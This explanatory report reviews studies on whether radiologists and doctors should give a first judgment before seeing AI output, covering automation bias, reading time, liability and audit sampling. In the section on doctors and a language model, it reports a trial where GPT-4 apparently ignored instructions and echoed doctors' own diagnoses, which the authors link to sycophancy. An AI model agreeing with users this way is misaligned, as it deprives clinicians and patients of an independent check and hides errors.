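Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Most of these women had no further tests, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for later cancers over two to three years. If, for example, 5% of the women (58) turn out to have had a cancer that the alert located, the radiologists would have accepted 204 of 262 correct alerts, a relative AI reliance of 0.78. They would have rejected 1,098 of 1,971 false ones, a relative self-reliance of 0.56. If none of the women had cancer, the relative AI reliance would be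 1, so the study can't show how well the radiologists chose until the follow-up is complete.

The first readings weren't fully independent either. Every mammogram that could trigger an alert lacked a "normal" tag, so a radiologist who saw the tags in the worklist had a reason to look at it more carefully. With blind first readings, radiologists would probably have missed more of these mammograms and seen more alerts.

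The "normal" tags might also have made radiologists less careful. Among tagged examinations, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000), which looks like deference to the tag. But the AI group recalled slightly more of the tagged women, 12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8, and deference should have lowered recalls. With so few cancers, the gap in detection may be due to chance, or the two groups may have contained different kinds of women.

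The second possibility is a real concern because the radiologists determined each examination's group by choosing which viewer to read it in, often after seeing whether it had a "normal" tag. Some read all the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and the rest in their usual software. They had practical reasons for this. Suspicious cases go to the consensus conference, where it was easier to display everyone's annotations if the readers had all used the same viewer. For part of the study, Vara's viewer also couldn't enlarge all four breast images at once, which helps with difficult cases.

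As a result, the control group contained more of the suspicious mammograms. The software tagged 59.4% of examinations as normal in the AI group and 53.3% in the control group. A simple comparison of cancer rates would have made the AI look less useful than it was, so Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, given which pair of radiologists read them and whether the software had tagged them.

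After this adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The adjustment can't account for anything else that led a radiologist to choose one viewer over the other, such as an obvious lump in an untagged mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues checked for leftover bias by analysing a pretend intervention that should have had no effect. The estimate was close to zero (0.8%), but its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a bias more than half as large as the reported effect.

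## Whether answering first changes the final decision

In the German screening programme, radiologists who had called a mammogram normal rejected 52% of the alerts that followed. Many of those rejections were probably right. In other cases, the radiologists may have been reluctant to change an answer they had just submitted, and might have agreed with the algorithm if its mark had been on the screen from the start. Asking for a first judgment may therefore change how reviewers respond to the algorithm, which is the behaviour it is supposed to record.

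The hopeful prediction is that answering first protects reviewers from deference, because they can compare their own opinion with the algorithm's output and notice when the output is wrong. The other prediction is that people stick to their first answer and so fail to use good advice.

Both predictions are that reviewers will follow the algorithm's output less often, but they differ on which outputs reviewers will stop following. Suppose a radiologist's own reading would differ from the algorithm's on 60 scans, and the algorithm is right on 40 of them.

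| | Right outputs followed (of 40) | Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the output from the start | 28 | 8 | |
| Answers first and is protected | 28 | 4 | 4 more |
| Answers first and clings | 14 | 4 | 10 fewer |

Reviewers followed the same number of wrong outputs in the last two rows, so an experiment has to report both columns to distinguish whether answering first protects reviewers from the algorithm's errors or makes them stick to their first answer regardless of whether the algorithm is right.

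The effect of clinging to a first answer also depends on how often the algorithm is right. If it were right on only 20 of the 60 scans and the radiologist followed right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before, she would follow 14 right outputs and 16 wrong ones. If clinging halved both numbers, she would lose seven correct answers and gain eight, so it would not lower her accuracy.

### Veterinary radiologists and 33 findings

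Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders in *Who Goes First?*. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other eight answered first, then clicked a button to reveal the results and could change their answers.

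Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The difference came almost entirely from findings that don't need urgent care (76% against 65%). For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may put more effort into critical findings and think less about the flags. They compared the two kinds of findings only after seeing the main results.

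The 60% threshold for flagging allowed a sharper test of the flags' effect. Findings with AI confidence of 59% and 61% should look much alike, so a sudden jump at the threshold in how often radiologists report findings probably comes from the flag. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the flags from the start and 11 for those who answered before seeing them.

Answering first therefore weakened the flag's influence, whether the AI was right or wrong. The clearest figures come from the findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, because the reference standard (the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists) is most reliable there. When the AI was right, radiologists agreed with it 96% of the time if they saw its results from the start and 94% if they answered first. When it was wrong, the figures were 38% and 34%. The larger drop for wrong outputs is consistent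 with the protection argument, but the differences are no larger than their margins of error.

Even taken at face value, these figures support showing the output first unless the AI is often wrong. With an AI that is right 94% of the time, as this one was overall, answering first would lose nearly two correct judgments in every hundred and gain about a quarter of one. The losses and gains would balance if the AI were right about two-thirds of the time.

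Overall accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the results from the start and 90% for those who answered first. Accuracy is a weak measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who left every box at its default of "no" would have scored 93%.

The eight radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds, revising 70 of 10,560 judgments. Fogliato and colleagues report that this was about 5% of the cases where the first judgment differed from the AI's (the switch fraction). By contrast, the GPs who estimated cancer risk adopted the algorithm's figure outright in 27% of their answers.

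These radiologists may have been as reluctant to reopen the form as to change their opinions. Changing an answer meant returning to a 33-item task they had just finished. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on the mental effort of returning to interrupted work, and a finding that people regret reversed decisions more, even when the reversal improves the outcome.

Participants who answered first also seem to have given less weight to disagreement with the AI. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% among those who saw the AI's results from the start. Both figures are uncertain, and some participants never asked for a second opinion.

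The experiment was small, and the researchers expected only about a 60% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for. They also used a lenient significance threshold (0.1 instead of the usual 0.05). The radiologists had one image per dog and no medical history, so they had less information than usual to challenge the AI with.

### Three radiologists and 500 ultrasound cases

An earlier experiment found a larger disadvantage to answering first. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018), three breast radiologists assessed 500 lumps on ultrasound. They rated how likely each lump was to be cancer, saw the software's assessment, and rated it again. At least four weeks later, they assessed 450 of the lumps with the software's assessment visible from the start. Barinov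 and colleagues call this second arrangement "independent" reading, although the radiologists had no chance to form their own opinion first.

The scores below run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. The software alone scored 0.86.

| Radiologist | Alone | After answering first, then seeing the output | With the output from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
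| 3 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

All three radiologists improved more when they saw the software's output from the start than when they answered first, and their average gain was about twice as large. None of the gains after answering first was statistically significant. The software was much more accurate than the radiologists, so reluctance to follow it made their decisions worse.

Barinov and colleagues attribute their result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports an existing opinion. They say earlier studies of detection software found little difference between the two orders because a radiologist searching for suspicious spots can add the software's marks to her own without contradicting herself. A radiologist judging whether one lump is cancer has already given an answer, so a different answer from the software contradicts hers.

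The explanation is plausible, but the order of the sessions could account for some of the result. All three radiologists gave their own answer before seeing the software's output in the first session, and saw the output from the start in the second. By the second session, they had already judged every lump once and had practised with the software on 500 cases. They also reassessed 50 lumps without the software in that session, which could have revealed an effect of practice, but the researchers used these readings only to measure consistency. The researchers' affiliations include Koios Medical, which develops decision-support software.

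### Experiments with lay people

Most of the evidence for answering first comes from studies of people working outside their own field. Green and Chen (2019) studied lay people's predictions about loans and defendants awaiting trial. According to Fogliato and colleagues, requiring participants to record a prediction before seeing the algorithm's improved accuracy marginally.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested having people decide before seeing the AI's advice, one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques meant to make people think instead of accepting an answer. Others make people request the advice or wait while it loads. Fogliato and colleagues report that participants who decided first relied less on wrong advice. On its own, this result is consistent with both rows of the table in which the radiologist answers first.

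In the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, Fogliato and colleagues found no anchoring and no clear gain in accuracy from answering first.

### Doctors and a language model

Language models bring a further complication, because the model may change its answer after seeing the doctor's.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned groups of US doctors to one of two ways of working with a customised version of GPT-4. The 70 doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Graders who didn't know who had written each answer scored the likely diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

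In one arrangement, 27 doctors gave the case to the model and used its analysis as they wrote their answers. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the model. The model generated its own analysis, compared it with the doctor's answers, and invited discussion before the doctor submitted final answers.

Doctors who started with the model scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%. The 3-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who started with the model scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

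These doctors were more willing to change their answers than the veterinary radiologists were. After they saw the model's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Fourteen of them wrote nothing to the model beyond the required input, but all of them still changed something in their answers.

The doctors' first answers averaged 75%. They knew that the model's help was coming, so they might have made less effort than usual. But in an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring, doctors with only ordinary references had a median score of 74%. The trials tested different groups of doctors, but the similar scores give little sign that expecting help made first answers worse.

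Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts showed signs that it was not doing so. They therefore checked 29 cases from each arrangement. In 14 of the 29 cases where the model had received the doctor's answer, its list of possible diagnoses contained all three that the doctor had first proposed. For comparison, they matched the lists from cases where doctors started with the model against other doctors' first answers to the same cases, and found complete overlap in only one of 29.

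Some overlap would be natural if the doctors were right, but it should be the same in both groups of cases. Everett and colleagues link the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Researchers attribute sycophancy partly to training that rewards answers people like.

The doctors made their first judgments before the model produced its output, but those judgments influenced the output. If an auditor counted how often the two agreed, the count would include some cases in which the model had followed the doctor. The model would also be less likely to correct a mistake in the judgment it was given.

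This could explain why doctors who answered first did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. They may have clung to their answers, but the model may also have given them weaker advice. The model's comparison of opinions was also a standard step for those who answered first and optional for the others. Telling the model to ignore the doctor's answer was not enough, but a hospital could keep the answer from influencing the analysis by having the software analyse the case and store the result before it receives the answer.

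A second trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), found that clinicians using a language model had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases, compared with 37.2% for those without one. Clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the model's. But the model alone scored 77.1%, so they left a lot of good advice unused. Holding on to their first answers could be one reason, but the trial mainly compared help with no help, so the shortfall can't be attributed to answering first.

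### Marks on request

Some systems delay part of the algorithm's output without asking the reviewer for a first judgment. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis from Radboud University, tested whether this reduces automation bias. Nine Dutch screening radiologists each read 150 mammograms under three conditions, in a random order of conditions and at least 18 days apart. One condition had no AI, and another showed all the AI's results from the start. The third showed the AI's overall category for the mammogram immediately, but the radiologists had to click a button to see which areas it had marked.

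Half of the mammograms showed cancer. Gommers deliberately included 48 mammograms on which the AI had given a cancer a low score or a healthy breast a high one.

| | No AI | Marks on request | All results from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 mammograms the AI scored well | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 48 mammograms the AI scored badly | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

In the second group, the AI gave every healthy mammogram a higher score than every cancer, so its result on the same scale would be 0. The radiologists did worse than guessing on these mammograms even without AI, which means that they and the AI tended to make the same mistakes. Seeing the AI's output lowered the radiologists' results further.

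Showing the AI's marks immediately rather than on request made almost no difference. Radiologists recalled 27% of cancers with a low AI score without AI, 20% with marks on request and 12% with everything visible, but the difference between the last two could be due to chance.

The experiment provides little evidence about answering first, because nobody recorded a first judgment and the AI's overall category was always visible. A radiologist who sees "low" before looking at the image already knows the most important part of the output. Gommers notes that hiding the category has not been tested.

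### Whether the first answer should stay visible

In the eye-tracking study that AuntMinnie described, led from the University of Nottingham, ten readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then assessed them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. They did not have their first judgments in front of them when they saw the AI's output. The system missed the cancer in 14 cases. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader found about ten of the 14 cancers alone and only five or six with the AI.

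If the first readings had been on the screen, a reader who had marked a cancer would have had to decide to delete the mark to agree with an AI that missed it. Without the first readings on the screen, the reader could agree with the AI simply by failing to look for the cancer a second time.

The same readers became better at dismissing false alarms. On mammograms where the AI wrongly marked a suspicious area, median specificity, the share of healthy cases they cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the study's lead author, Adnan Taib, who attributes this to readers looking at false marks more quickly and superficially. But the AI round always came second, so readers may instead have become more reluctant to recall women, which would also lead them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Ruling this out would require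 a second round without AI. Hall also lists the readers' limited experience with AI as a limitation of the study.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents with three to 12 months' experience of breast imaging read mammograms of 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they read them again with an AI's output on the screen, along with their earlier BI-RADS category and confidence rating.

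The residents changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%), usually in the direction the AI suggested. When the AI reported high suspicion, 63 of 66 changes were upward, and when it found nothing, 67 of 79 were downward. Of the 216 changes, 131 brought the reading closer to the category two experts had agreed on and 80 took it further away.

Cîrlig and colleagues warn that seeing the earlier category may have anchored the residents, so a fresh reading with AI might have produced more changes. A fresh reading would also have produced more changes unrelated to the AI. When Barinov and colleagues had radiologists reread 50 ultrasound cases after four weeks, without the software, their two sets of ratings had rank correlations of only 0.53 to 0.60, where 1 means the same order both times. Showing the earlier answer removes much of this random variation. It may also remove some real second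 thoughts, and nobody can say how many because Cîrlig's study had no group that reread the mammograms without AI.

Whether to show reviewers their first answer therefore depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to know what the output changed should keep the first answer visible, because any difference is then more likely to be deliberate. A service that wants a fresh assessment should hide it, though a reviewer who answered a minute ago will remember it. A compromise would be to show the reviewer her notes on what she saw but not her verdict, and to make her re-enter her final answer even if it is the same, as the GPs did. None of the experiments described here compared a visible first answer with a hidden one.

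Cîrlig and colleagues also asked the residents why they had changed an answer, which is useful whatever stays on the screen.

| Reason given | Changes of category (216) | Changes of confidence only (325) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI pointed out something overlooked | 79 | 18 |
| Trusted the AI over their own judgment | 70 | 271 |
| Other or unclear | 67 | 36 |

The first reason is like that of the loan officer who reopened the file, and the second is deference by the residents' own account. People don't always know why they changed their minds, but asking takes seconds and gives an auditor somewhere to start. The second column shows that a resident could keep the same category and still defer to the AI on how sure to be.

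Residents changed their answers much more often when they were unsure, revising 27.0% of the categories they had rated 2 out of 5 for confidence and 3.6% of those they had rated 5. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School to have clinicians answer first and rate their confidence, then show them AI assistance only when they are unsure. This would show less advice to clinicians who are unlikely to take it, but those who were confident and wrong would never see the AI's output.

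### Why the results differ

The algorithm's accuracy explains part of the pattern. The software in Barinov and colleagues' study was far better than the radiologists, so anything that reduced its influence was likely to lower the radiologists' scores. The experiments that favour answering first tend to count how often people follow wrong advice, and on that measure any reduction in the algorithm's influence looks like an improvement.

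Accuracy can't explain why some professionals changed so few answers and others so many. Fogliato and colleagues' veterinary radiologists adopted the algorithm's answer in about one disagreement in 20, while Pesapane and colleagues' radiologists abandoned a correct first reading in about a third of the cases where the output had been altered. The size of the alteration may matter. Pesapane and colleagues moved each category by one step, and it is easier to accept that a mammogram belongs in the next category than that a finding you called absent is present. Everett and colleagues' doctors also received written reasons, which they could check against the case, whereas the veterinary radiologists received only a flag and a percentage.

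Expertise may also matter, since people with weak opinions have less reason to stick to them. But almost all the experts in these studies judged medical cases, and almost all the lay people made other kinds of predictions, so the effects of expertise and task are hard to separate. Chance is another possible explanation, since one experiment had only three radiologists and another had only six.

The evidence that answering first can make experts use the algorithm's output less is stronger than the evidence that it helps them tell good outputs from bad. No experiment here clearly shows that people who answer first reject more wrong outputs while still accepting as many right ones.

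An audit will therefore tend to understate the algorithm's influence if it asks reviewers to answer first when they ordinarily see the output from the start. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the eight radiologists who answered first made about 1,160 judgments on flagged findings and added 47 findings after seeing the flags, an increase of about four percentage points. They ended up reporting 65% of the flagged findings, so they would have reported about 61% without the AI. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, seeing the flags from the start raised reporting by about ten points, but the record of first and final judgments captured only four of them.

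## What first judgments cost in time and staff

Recording a reviewer's first judgment takes time, even if the record captures only part of the algorithm's influence. A hospital that asks radiologists to answer before they see the output pays for the unaided reading, a second pass once the output appears, and software that hides the output and locks the first answer. It also loses any time the algorithm would have saved if radiologists had used it from the start, which matters most to a hospital that bought the algorithm to shorten the work.

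*Performance and reading time of lung nodule identification on multidetector CT* (2021) allows a rough estimate of reading time. Three junior and three senior readers looked for lung nodules of up to 10 mm on 150 CT scans, once under each arrangement below. The last column shows how long 10,000 such scans would take.

| Arrangement | Seconds per scan | Hours for 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 156 | 433 |
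| Concurrent reading | 124 | 344 |
| Second-reader protocol | 197 | 547 |

The second pass made the second-reader protocol 41 seconds slower per scan than reading without software. Concurrent reading would have been 32 seconds faster than reading without software, so answering first takes 73 seconds longer per scan than concurrent reading. Over 10,000 scans, that adds 203 hours, or about five 40-hour weeks for one radiologist. A hospital that compared the protocol only with its unaided routine would count 114 hours and miss nearly half the added time.

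Reading studies don't give a price for the software that locks the first answer. The extra clicks matter more when each reading is short. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median time per case fell from six seconds to three with AI. If entering and locking a first answer took five seconds, it would add about 4% to a two-minute CT reading but would take longer than the whole AI-assisted ultrasound reading.

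A hospital can't pass the first judgment to cheaper staff, because only the reviewer's own first judgment can show whether the reviewer later changed their mind. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* reports that four radiologists read scans 0.1 to 3.8 minutes faster on average when they had a radiographer's findings. But those findings are advice too, so a radiologist who sees them first has not judged the scan independently.

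### Older and current software

How much of the time saving is lost depends on the software. Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, explain that traditional detection programs follow predefined rules, thresholds and patterns, whereas newer ones learn the relevant features from images. Two studies of older programs timed all three arrangements. Researchers from the University of Verona presented one in 2010, which AuntMinnieEurope describes in *Lung CAD performs best as second reader*. In the other, *CT colonography*, Taylor, Charman and colleagues (2008) had ten radiologists look for polyps on CT scans of the colon. Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided detection of lung nodules on multidetector CT*, timed six radiologists with an older program but reported no unaided times. *Comparison of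 two reader modes of computer-aided diagnosis in lung nodules* tested a deep-learning program with eight readers and 40 scans.

| Study | Software | Unaided | Concurrent | Second-reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verona, lung (AuntMinnieEurope) | Older | 135 s | 195 s | 330 s |
| Taylor and colleagues, colon | Older | 11 min | 12 min | 15 min |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, lung | Older | Not reported | 132 s | 210 s |
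| *Performance and reading time of lung nodule identification on multidetector CT* | Deep learning | 156 s | 124 s | 197 s |
| *Comparison of two reader modes of computer-aided diagnosis in lung nodules* | Deep learning | 235 s | 165 s | 294 s |

The second-reader protocol took longer than concurrent reading in every study. With the older programs, concurrent reading was no faster than reading without software, so answering first added only the time of the second pass. The deep-learning programs did make concurrent reading faster, so radiologists who answered first lost that time saving as well as spending time on the second pass. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD boosts polyp detection on CTC for intermediate readers too* (2014) reports a similar result for older colon software, which added two to six minutes as a second reader and no time as a concurrent one.

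These studies used different scans and readers, so the table can't show how much of the contrast comes from the software. The deep-learning programs are several years old. If newer ones save more time, readers who answer first will give up a larger saving.

Practice probably doesn't explain why concurrent reading was faster. In the 2021 lung study, readers used the software concurrently eight weeks after the other two arrangements, so familiarity could have made them faster. But in *Comparison of two reader modes*, the second-reader sessions were the slowest even though they came last, when readers had already seen every scan twice.

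Geppert and colleagues systematically reviewed 11 studies of current software for lung cancer screening. Two of the studies timed radiologists with and without concurrent AI. One found a median of 86 seconds with AI and 160 without, and the other found a mean of 98 seconds with AI and 132 without. The review includes the 2021 lung study, the only one with both protocols, but reports only its accuracy. Geppert and colleagues judged all 11 studies to be at high risk of bias and note that radiologists behave differently in laboratory tests than in the clinic, so a hospital should time its own readers before budgeting.

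The time AI saves can also depend on experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI shortened the average reading by 64 seconds for inexperienced readers and 36 seconds for very experienced ones. Answering first would therefore add the most time for inexperienced readers. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers were also the most easily misled by wrong suggestions.

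### What the extra time buys

For lung nodules, the extra time seems to produce a record of the reader's own judgment and little else. In the 2021 study, readers found 64% of nodules alone, 82% under the second-reader protocol and 80% with concurrent reading. In *Comparison of two reader modes*, they found under 45% alone, 67% under the second-reader protocol and 65% with concurrent reading, with almost identical numbers of false alarms under the two protocols. The difference in detection between the protocols was not statistically significant in either study.

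Answering first may find a few more patients with polyps. In *Incremental benefit of computer-aided detection* (2011), 16 experienced radiologists read scans of 112 patients, half of whom had polyps. The second-reader protocol, in which they answered first, increased the share of patients with polyps that they found by 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.8). Concurrent reading increased it by 4.5 points (0.8 to 8.2). The intervals overlap a lot, so the true difference between the protocols could be close to zero.

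Taylor and colleagues found that the second-reader protocol took 2.9 minutes longer per patient than concurrent reading, or 290 minutes longer for 100 patients. If the gap of 2.5 points is real and 50 of those patients had polyps, the extra time would identify 1.25 more of them, at nearly four hours each. If only ten had polyps, each additional patient identified would take about 19 hours.

Readers may find fewer polyps with concurrent reading because they hurry over areas that the software hasn't marked. AuntMinnie's *Concurrent CAD read yields greater VC efficiency, at a cost* reports some support for this from a study by Taylor and colleagues. The software had failed to mark 32% of the polyps that readers found unaided but at least one reader missed during concurrent reading. But it had marked the other 68%, so hurrying over unmarked areas can't be the main explanation. Taylor and colleagues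 suggest that many false marks lead readers to take the correct ones less seriously.

### Reluctance, placeholders and drift

The timings assume that people follow the protocol, and they may not want to. Buçinca and colleagues found that lay participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance on the AI. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* suggests that radiologists' reluctance to use second-reader software may come from having to go through each scan twice, which is a plausible explanation but not a measured one.

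A reviewer who resents the extra step can type a placeholder, such as "clear", to unlock the output. Suppose an auditor collects 500 first judgments from a service where the algorithm flags 20% of cases as suspicious. If every answer is honest, the reviewer and the algorithm disagree on 50 cases and the reviewer switches to the algorithm's answer on 25, a switch fraction of 0.50. Now suppose 100 of the 500 answers are "clear" placeholders. The algorithm flags 20 of those cases, and the reviewer, who looks at them properly only after seeing the output, agrees with it on 18. The 400 honest answers produce 40 disagreements and 20 switches. The switch fraction rises to 38 out of 60, or 0.63, so the reviewer appears to defer more than they do.

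None of the studies described here counted placeholder answers in a working service. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors' first answers were about as good as those of doctors who had no AI to wait for. This is somewhat reassuring, but the doctors knew that researchers would grade their answers.

Entry times are a poor way to catch placeholders, because honest readings vary so much in length. One reader in the breast ultrasound study, with 17 years' experience, took a median of nine seconds without AI, but a quarter of those readings took four seconds or less and another quarter took 40 or more. A rule that flagged every answer under five seconds would wrongly flag a quarter of this reader's cases. Withholding the output on a random share of cases is a better deterrent, but in a live service some patients would go without the algorithm's help, at least until the software reveals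 the output after the reviewer has finished.

A slower problem is drift, in which a hospital installs software as a second reader and, over some months, radiologists start opening the marks before they have finished looking. They have a strong incentive to do so. Concurrent reading was 73 to 129 seconds faster per scan in the two deep-learning studies, so a radiologist who reads 40 scans a day would save between 49 and 86 minutes by switching to it. In Taylor and colleagues' study, readers could turn the marks on and off whenever they used the software, and a viewer with such a button relies on readers' self-discipline to follow the protocol.

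Evidence on how often this happens is also missing. The closest example is the German screening programme, where radiologists often chose between two viewers after seeing the algorithm's "normal" tag, which shows that they will use software in whatever way is convenient for them.

Drift biases the record in the opposite direction from placeholders. A radiologist who looks at the marks early and then enters a "first" answer will mostly enter the algorithm's answer, and an auditor will count the case as independent agreement. If reviewers used to disagree with the algorithm on 10% of cases and now disagree on 7%, they may have improved, or they may be looking early in about 30% of cases. An auditor could tell which from a log of when the marks first appeared on the screen, if the software keeps one.

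### A possible benefit in court

Answering first might protect the radiologist if a patient sues. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues tested this in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). They asked 282 people to act as jurors in a hypothetical case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives a blood-thinning drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

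Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it. The radiologist's conclusion and the patient's injury were the same in both versions.

| Version | Participants | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, after the AI's result | 142 | 106 (74.7%) |
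| Two readings, before and after the AI's result | 140 | 74 (52.9%) |

The difference of about 22 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist after one reading, but the increase calculated from the figures is 41%. Even with two readings, more than half sided with the patient.

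A written story is a weak substitute for a trial, where jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another before they decide. According to Penn State's account, the researchers used a hypothetical case because real verdicts are scarce, since most malpractice claims settle out of court and the rest take years. The study did not explore why the second reading helped. Jurors may have valued the extra effort or the independent opinion, and a second look without an earlier unaided answer might have impressed them just as much.

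The story also had the AI right and the radiologist wrong throughout. If a radiologist correctly reports a bleed, then changes her answer after seeing an AI result of "normal", a patient's lawyer could use her locked first judgment to prove that she gave up a correct answer. The experiment did not test how jurors would react to that evidence.

Telling jurors how often the AI makes mistakes might achieve some of the same benefit without extra reading. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same team. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. A third did so when they were told how often the AI's negative results are wrong. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that people who knew the AI's error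 rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who wrongly disagreed with it. He describes reading twice as a trade-off between longer reading times and lower liability that each practice has to weigh.

### Recording a sample

An organisation needs a first judgment on every case if it wants legal protection on every case, but it needs far fewer if it only wants to know how its reviewers use the algorithm.

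Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases a year and its software picks a random 5% for an unaided first answer. On the other 95%, reviewers see the output from the start. If reviewer and algorithm initially disagree on 10% of the 500 sampled cases, the auditor gets 50 disagreements from which to calculate a switch fraction. When the true fraction is near one half, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points either way

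The table shows what larger samples would achieve, assuming that answering first takes 73 seconds per scan, as in the 2021 lung study.

| Share of cases sampled | First judgments | Disagreements | Margin (percentage points) | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 50 | 14 | 10 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 200 | 7 | 41 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 203 |

Ten hours a year is a modest amount of time for learning whether reviewers give way to the algorithm in about a third of disagreements or about two-thirds. But 50 disagreements are enough only for an estimate across the whole service. Split evenly among ten reviewers, they leave five each, and each reviewer's rate has a margin of error of about 44 percentage points. The margin also grows when the cases where the algorithm was wrong are analysed separately. If it was wrong in 15 of the 50, the estimate of how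 often reviewers resist its errors has a margin of about 25 points. Having two experts spend 156 seconds each on every disagreement to set the reference standard would add a little over four hours.

A second-look control takes more time. In *Enhanced pneumothorax visualization in ICU patients using portable chest radiography*, five readers interpreted the same chest X-rays twice without help, and the second reading took 10% to 46% less time than the first. If the same held for CT scans that take 156 seconds to read, a second look would take 84 to 140 seconds, and adding one to 250 of the sampled cases would take six to ten hours.

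#### Targeted samples

Sampling more heavily where disagreements are common finds more of them for the same effort. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 cases are hard, with disagreement on 30%, and the other 8,000 are easy, with disagreement on 5%. A random 5% sample contains about 100 hard cases and 400 easy ones, which yield the same 50 disagreements as before. A sample of 400 hard cases and 100 easy ones yields 125.

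Targeting hard cases yields more disagreements but skews the estimate for the whole service. If reviewers switch in 40% of disagreements on hard cases and 65% on easy ones, the switch fraction for the whole service is 50%, but the targeted sample gives 41% because most of its disagreements are on hard cases. The auditor can correct this by weighting each group by its share of all disagreements, 60% for hard cases and 40% for easy ones. But the estimate for easy cases then depends on only five disagreements, so the overall margin grows from 14 points to about 18. For hard cases alone, the margin shrinks from about 18 points to nine. Targeting is therefore worthwhile for an auditor who cares mainly about hard cases, but counterproductive for one who wants a single figure for the service.

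Targeting can also reveal something about the algorithm's output. In this example, four out of five requests for a first judgment concern hard cases. If the software defines "hard" by the algorithm's uncertainty, a reviewer who knows this can guess from the request that the algorithm is unsure, so the first judgment is no longer independent. Defining the groups by something the reviewer can already see, such as scan type or loan size, is safer.

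#### Whether reviewers behave differently when sampled

Reviewers who are asked to record a first answer know that the case is in the sample and may take more care over it. Answering first may also weaken the output's influence, as it did for the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study, so the sample may understate deference on the other 95% of cases.

Random selection allows a check that needs no extra reading. The sampled cases should resemble the rest, so reviewers' final decisions should match the output about equally often in both groups unless seeing the output first changes how often they defer to it. Suppose reviewers initially agree with the algorithm on 90% of sampled cases and switch to its answer in half of the disagreements, so they end up agreeing on 95%. If they would have given way in 70% of those disagreements had they seen the output from the start, agreement on the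 unsampled cases would be 97%.

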